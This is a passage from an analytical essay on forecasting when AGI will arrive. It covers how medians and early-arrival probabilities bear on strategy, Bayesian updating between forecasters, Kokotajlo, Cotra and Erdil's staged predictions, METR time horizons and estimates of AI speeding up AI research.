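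The *FAQ* also gives an argument that doesn't depend on exact dates. People choose the area that seems most important without checking how many others have done the same, so slow projects can end up with far too little support even if everyone is right that AGI will probably come soon. Tsvi asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on speeding up human intelligence amplification. Greenblatt and Tsvi both appeal to neglect, Greenblatt to support work on early arrival and Tsvi to support work on late arrival. Both can be right if the world as a whole neglects early arrival and the people who already worry about AI neglect slow projects.

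### Does it matter exactly when?

Greenblatt doesn't think moderate differences between forecasts matter much for deciding what to do. He says that a median of 15 years instead of 6 "doesn't make that big of a difference", but that going from a 20 percent to a 50 percent chance of full automation of AI research within three years should potentially change people's strategy substantially. Mowshowitz quotes this passage and agrees with it in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* (2025).

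The difference between the two medians matters less for a typical project than it might seem. If both forecasts had the same spread as Ord's, a ten-year project would keep 32 percent of its value with the 6-year median and 65 percent with the 15-year median. This twofold difference is often smaller than the difference in quality between two projects. But under the same forecasts, the chance of arrival within three years would be 26 percent with the 6-year median and 7 percent with the 15-year median. A shorter median usually comes with a higher chance of very early arrival, which Greenblatt does consider important.

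Tsvi replied "Wrong" to Mowshowitz's post. Several funders had told him that they wouldn't support reprogenetics because AGI was coming too soon. He guessed that, if their position was coherent, they meant something like a 90 percent chance of AGI within twenty years, and said it would then matter whether the right figure was 90 percent or 40. A project that takes twenty years keeps 10 percent of its expected value if the chance is 90 percent, and 60 percent if it is 40. A funder who requires at least half the original value should therefore fund the project at 40 percent but not at 90. Forecasters A and B would put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 99 percent and 45 percent, respectively.

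Greenblatt and Tsvi are mostly thinking about different decisions. Someone choosing between safety projects that will produce results within three years needs the chance of arrival in that time and can ignore the chance within twenty years, which someone funding a generation of children needs. Greenblatt allows that fairly precise forecasts help some people who already work on safety set priorities, but he calls this use "pretty niche".

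Greenblatt's own probabilities for early arrival show how hard it is to be precise. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered the chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to about 15. Eight months later, in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), he raised it to a little under 30 percent and described his guesses as rather unstable. Anyone who changed careers after the first revision would have had reason to change back after the second. But both changes were smaller than the jump from 20 to 50 percent that he thinks should affect strategy.

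Others argue that people already know enough to act. In 2022, a policy researcher at OpenAI wrote that most useful actions, such as better risk assessment, coordination between AI companies and serious regulation, made sense for any reasonable AGI arrival date. The researcher's team had been confident that language and image generation would improve greatly between 2020 and 2022, but this had not helped them prepare very much. A commenter answered that if AGI is twice as likely within ten years, it is worth spending twice as much on measures that help only in that case. The researcher accepted that large funding decisions might be more sensitive to dates than the policies the researcher had listed.

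The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, made a stronger version of the argument in 2025, saying that people had known for at least two years that the risk was "too high and too close" and that a good plan shouldn't change whenever a new model comes out. The leader had seen people abandon projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones, which usually turned out to be worse. These people had treated the median date as a deadline after which nothing counted.

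That is a fair criticism of how people use medians, but "too close" is already a judgement about early arrival. Someone who gave it almost no chance would have no reason to support an immediate pause. A commenter also listed decisions that depend on when the most important choices about AI will be made:

- Political strategy depends on whether the current US administration will make those choices.
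- Public campaigns matter more if the people who make them will still remember what campaigners said in 2025.
- A young researcher who goes to graduate school may miss them.
- Philanthropists have several reasons to spend later, but these are much weaker if the important choices are only a few years away.
- Technical safety research on today's models is worth more if the most powerful future models resemble them.

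The same commenter thought that most people, including many who will make important decisions, don't yet believe that very powerful AI could come within the decade, and that forecasts based on evidence had helped get governments' attention. The campaigner was more sceptical, arguing that forecasts create panic and lead people to quibble about dates instead of facing the evidence behind them.

### When a named year passes

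Critics of the title *AI 2027* pointed out that people who name an early year in a warning can lose credibility if the year passes without the predicted changes. Ord worries that by 2035, people who work on catastrophic AI risks may have lost much of their influence because the changes they talked about still haven't happened. He advises people who take late arrival seriously to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if it happens.

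Warnings also have a break-even chance, because they take little effort to give but damage credibility if AI comes late. On Ord's forecast, a warning about the next five years is worth giving only if its benefit if AI comes early is more than four times the harm if it comes late. On A's forecast, the benefit has to be only 1.7 times the harm. Someone who expects a late arrival therefore has more reason to be careful about naming a year, even if they agree with A about when the chance of arrival reaches ten percent.

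A forecast can lose credibility before the year it names arrives. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people found it disappointing. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* argues that this conclusion would be reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. But one model's release couldn't rule out AGI within the longer periods that matter to policy, especially since GPT-5 was roughly in line with the existing trend.

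Mowshowitz compares Krishnan's reaction to that of someone who heard in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war was rising and decided in 1911 that the danger had passed. He also compares it to hearing about Covid in November 2019 and calling it a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody you knew had caught it. The comparisons show that a quiet early period can't refute a warning about a longer one, but they don't show that the warning about AI is right, because he chose two warnings that came true.

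In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. By September, Mowshowitz put the share at about 40 percent of all code, and at 20 to 25 percent of the code that companies put to use. He concluded that people should give Anthropic's forecasts less weight, mainly on how quickly AI spreads. That is sensible, since the error concerned a specific claim with a deadline, but it would be a mistake to stop preparing for early arrival because one company had been too confident.

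The next test will probably be Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research rejected that forecast in a post but still expected that by then AI might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast. It also expected AI to succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled engineer there a full working day. If that happens, Anthropic's critics will be right about the forecast while AI is advancing quickly.

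Sceptics' own dates can also be early enough to matter. After GPT-5's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the New York Times that governments should rethink policies built on inflated expectations of AI. Mowshowitz reports that Marcus expects AGI in about 8 to 15 years and considers 2029 very unlikely. A minister who read only the article might put off slow preparations such as training experts and building institutions. If Marcus is right about the dates, a programme that takes ten years to produce results would have to start now, and might still be too late.

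## What evidence could separate the two camps?

Waiting, the most direct test of two forecasts, doesn't separate them if both gave the same probability to what happened. Suppose forecasters A and B both give AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within three years, but A's median is 6 years and B's is 25. If AI hasn't arrived after three years, both had given that outcome a 90 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two forecasts by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it beforehand. Here that ratio is one, so the odds stay the same.

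Both should still revise their own forecasts. Each removes the 10 percent assigned to the period that has passed and scales the other 90 percent up to 100, so the new median is the date at which the old forecast reached 55 percent. A's median moves about five months later, and B's moves almost six years later. The table repeats the calculation for other periods, counting all dates from the start.

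| Years without arrival | Chance A gave this | Chance B gave this | Odds for B over A | A's new median | B's new median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 94% | 0.96 to 1 | 6.1 years | 28.5 years |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 1 to 1 | 6.4 years | 30.8 years |
| 5 | 63% | 83% | 1.3 to 1 | 7.8 years | 35.3 years |
| 10 | 17% | 71% | 4.1 to 1 | 12.5 years | 46.2 years |

Two years without arrival would favour A very slightly, because B thought very early arrival more likely. If arrival still hasn't happened by year 10, someone who began undecided should give B about an 80 percent chance of being the better forecaster.

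B's median also recedes faster than the calendar advances, from 25 years away at the start to 36 years away at year 10. A forecaster with a wide forecast should expect her date to recede when nothing happens, even though people complain that AI always seems to be 25 years off. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should reduce its uncertainty on average, but that its uncertainty might grow if the data pointed to longer timelines, because the probability would spread over more years in the right tail.

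If AI arrived in the fifth year, that would favour A by about 4.5 to 1, but the evidence would come too late for the forecasts to be useful. Useful evidence has to appear years earlier, and the two camps have to assign it different probabilities.

### Signs named in advance

At the end of the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo looked for evidence that could separate the two camps. He sketched six stages of progress, and each participant said what probability they would give to AGI by 2027 after seeing each stage happen on schedule.

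| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any stage | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a better model that can use a screen, mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Third quarter of 2024: the model becomes a general assistant that works in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Third quarter of 2025: millions treat AI as a coworker, and researchers at AI companies are said to be twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
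| 5. Early 2026: AI does nearly all the AI research inside its company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Third quarter of 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first four stages together would have multiplied Kokotajlo's odds by 9, Cotra's by 12 and Erdil's by about 7. The three roughly agreed on how strong this evidence was, and their odds would have ended up far apart mainly because they started far apart.

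Stage 5 would have multiplied Erdil's odds by 44 and the others' by about 2. He took it to mean that AI was doing practically all the work of running an AI company, which he thought would require AGI. On that reading, stage 5 would give little warning of AGI. Cotra pointed out that AI might do the research while people managed it. Erdil said that in that case his probability would be far below 95 percent and might not rise at all from stage 4.

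Erdil also thought the stages were too vague for anyone to say later whether they had happened. Kokotajlo later described a clearer test the two had worked out over dinner. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who has many ideas for machine learning experiments but doesn't code. By his account, he thought AI would probably be able to replace the engineers he needed within four years, and Erdil thought it probably wouldn't within fifteen. If Kokotajlo gave success within four years a 70 percent chance and Erdil gave it 15 percent (invented figures), success by then would favour Kokotajlo by nearly 5 to 1, and failure would favour Erdil by nearly 3 to 1.

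Kokotajlo made a similar commitment to a commenter who doubted that AI would complete week-long software projects within four years. The commenter thought language models lacked the long-term memory and the ability to explore a problem that such work needs. Kokotajlo agreed that AGI required both, and said he would admit to having been "totally wrong about something" if there was no significant progress on them in four years, which would be late 2027.

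### How 2024 to 2026 turned out

In early 2025, the participants reviewed the dialogue with Greenblatt, who compared events with Erdil's median scenario. Greenblatt noted that OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024 and that AI companies' revenue seemed to triple each year. At that rate, revenue would reach the $30 billion in Erdil's scenario in 2026, after three years instead of ten. Erdil had also suggested that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and Greenblatt expected it in under two.

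Progress in mathematics and revenue had been two or three times as fast as Erdil expected, but he shortened his median only from 40 years to 30. Coherence over long tasks, independent action and planning had improved at about the rate he expected. He had based his long forecast on weaknesses in these areas, and a maths medal gave him little evidence about them.

Cotra changed her mind more. In late 2023 and early 2024 she had funded several benchmarks of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master them in two to three years, but it seemed on course to do so in one to one and a half. She shortened her timelines substantially, bringing them close to Greenblatt's, which were about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's.

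Commenters disputed even that evidence. One pointed out that in a recent government test using Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, almost every model had failed all ten attempts at nearly every task that took people more than 40 minutes. Another replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, so ordinary experts would take much longer.

Cotra had also expected an AI assistant that could book flights and restaurants reliably enough for her to use, but none existed. She thought her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's if both the assistants and the fast benchmark progress had appeared. He barely counted the missing assistants against his forecast, because he expected useful ones only a year or two before superintelligence. By her account, many people strongly believe such products should come long before anything dangerous, Kokotajlo hardly believes it, and she is in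 between. The lack of such assistants is therefore strong evidence for long timelines to some people and almost no evidence to others.

In 2026 Kokotajlo returned to his six stages and wrote that AI was at roughly stage 4, a few months late, although models still didn't learn continually from their work. He later said it was perhaps between stages 3 and 4. Another commenter noted that if stage 4 had arrived, the three participants should put the probability of AGI within about two and a half years at 90, 75 and 30 percent. The commenter added that their actual estimates all seemed lower.

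Erdil could no longer remember what he had meant by stage 4, but he didn't think there was a 30 percent chance of superintelligent AGI over the next few years. He judged that progress since 2023 had been at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected, and that it would have had to be above the 90th to justify raising his probability from 6 percent to 30. He added that his median predictions had been consistently too slow because he had been hedging against a possible bottleneck in scaling.

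Someone in the same discussion suggested that the scenario fits events well if every waiting time is multiplied by 1.7. On that schedule, stage 3 came at the end of 2025, and stage 4 is due at the end of 2026, stage 5 around September 2027 and stage 6 in mid-2028. Kokotajlo pointed out that the scenario had been a thought experiment and that his own median was a year or two later. In 2023 he expected AGI around 2027 and superintelligence within a year, so the stretched scenario is close to his actual forecast. The dates for the last two stages are only extrapolations, and the camps disagree most about those stages.

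### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has traced its lead forecasters' medians back to before 2022. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level machine intelligence a 30 percent chance by 2040, which the group reads as a median of about 2070. By early 2020 he had raised that to 40 percent, which suggests a median of about 2050. By the end of 2022, after he joined OpenAI, his median was 2027.

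As Lifland raised his early probabilities, his medians moved earlier. In 2021 his forecast was roughly Karnofsky's, with a little over 10 percent by 2036 and a median of about 2060. In July 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests, MATH and MMLU, he gave about 20 percent by 2036 and a median of about 2050. A lognormal curve through the 2022 figures puts his ten percent date at about 2032, roughly four years earlier than in 2021, while his median moved ten years. By January 2026 his ten percent date was 2028 or earlier and his median was 2035. Over the whole period, his median moved 25 years and his ten percent date at least eight.

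Some of the movement in forecasts comes from time passing without AGI. Kokotajlo's median slipped by two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. With the spread calculated earlier for his forecasts, nine months without AGI would explain only about five months of that slip. His ten percent date would have moved from early 2026 to spring 2027, about half as far as the median.

In the summer of 2025, Lifland's median also moved later, after corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its estimates earlier again, partly because METR's measured time horizons were growing faster than it had assumed. Small shifts shouldn't carry much weight, though. Responding to that update, one forecaster who had placed themselves between Kokotajlo and Lifland found on checking that their figures were close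 to Lifland's, and admitted that their views were not very stable on reflection.

In successive surveys, AI Impacts asked different samples of researchers when machines would beat people at every task. The 2016 respondents gave a 50 percent chance of this happening within 45 years.

| Survey | Ten percent date | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 |
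| December 2024 | – | 2042 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the ten percent date moved four years later, mostly because time had passed without arrival, while the median hardly moved. A lognormal curve through the 2016 figures, updated only on those six years without arrival, gives a ten percent date of 2028 and a median of 2065. The 2022 survey's median was five years before that, so other evidence had probably moved it a little earlier. In 2023 the ten percent date moved two years earlier and the median thirteen, despite another year without arrival. Something other than the passage of time must have changed researchers' minds, and the obvious candidate is the progress in language models after ChatGPT.

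The Metaculus median for AGI moved from 2031 to October 2032 between April 2025 and July 2026, so the expected wait stayed at about six years. Individual forecasts on the site have changed far more. In 2020, Lifland's median for the site's easier question, about "weakly general AI", was 2041, and the site's median for that question is now 2028.

### What task lengths can show

Forecasters cite METR's time horizons more than any other measure of progress. In 2025 Kokotajlo noted that AI could succeed half the time on tasks of about 40 minutes, and that this length was doubling roughly every 200 days. At that rate it would reach an eight-hour working day in about two years. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, so AI passed eight hours sooner than that rate implied.

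The short-timeline camp sees the growth in AI time horizons as a steady trend that has beaten expectations. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for an automated coder, measured at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one.

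An AI with a 12-hour horizon still can't do most professionals' daily work. Kokotajlo noted the reason in 2025. METR measures how long people need for the tasks that AI completes half the time, which is different from AI doing people's tasks as well as they do. Someone in the long-timeline camp can accept every METR figure and still doubt that success on self-contained software tasks carries over to jobs with changing instructions and incomplete information.

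Disagreement about how long a horizon AI needs is not enough to explain the gap between the two camps' medians. The two horizon requirements in the first *AI 2027* model, 1.5 months and ten years, are just over six doublings apart. That is about two years if the horizon doubles every four months, and under four years if it doubles every seven. To get a median decades away, someone has to expect the trend to slow sharply or the measure to miss something essential.

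More measurements of AI time horizons may not settle the disagreement. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August 2026 that it isn't clear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. METR has warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in 2026 that recent results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. Someone who thinks benchmarks track the abilities that matter for AGI should expect the panel's AGI date to be too late as well. But if an expert had always expected AI to do very well on tests and poorly in most jobs, high scores are about as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near. She should become less confident in her benchmark forecasts without necessarily changing her AGI date. Lifland's 2022 revision is an example of the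 first response, and Erdil's 2025 revision is an example of the second.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A more direct sign is whether AI speeds up AI research, since many short timelines depend on it. In August the AI Futures Project began using estimates of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Its simplest model subtracts 1 from that factor, so that no speed-up counts as zero, and assumes the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and gives a date of around May 2028.

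The starting uplift is uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated about 4. Starting from 1.04, the same model gives spring 2030, two years later. As with time horizons, most of the disagreement between the camps has to be about whether the trend will continue.

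Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds because the same few people chose the settings for all three methods. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the settings, but may still have favoured its existing views.

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that around 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. It would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows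 development. By their rough definition, a company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent.

In the 2023 discussion, Erdil compared doubling the speed of AI research to raising the economic value AI produces from $100 billion a year to $10 trillion. Kokotajlo thought a doubling would be easy while many simple improvements remained. If METR's central estimate is right, Kokotajlo's view looks better, but the estimate covers one company and has a wide range. A doubling while simple improvements remain also doesn't show that AI can take over the rest of the research.

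In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the move towards earlier dates is right, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 percent. He argues that many people should have moved months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is among those who have moved a long way. In 2023 Cotra guessed that his timelines were perhaps a little longer than hers, but he now predicts very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause.

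Confident forecasts are easier to test than a date by which both camps give a ten percent chance of arrival. Suppose three forecasters give a superhuman AI researcher a 60, 45 and 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, that favors the second forecaster over the first by only about 1.4 to 1, but the third over the first by 2.25 to 1. If it has arrived, that favors the first over the third by 6 to 1.

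A deliberate slowdown would spoil this test, because AI could then arrive late even if the short-timeline camp had been right about the technology. When a commenter on the 2023 dialogue asked how anyone could tell whether this had happened, Kokotajlo suggested looking at the computing power used in the largest training run in 2030. If it was about the same as in 2023, he said, governments must have intervened. If it was several factors of ten larger, and companies were still training the same kind of system without reaching AGI, he would say he had been wrong.
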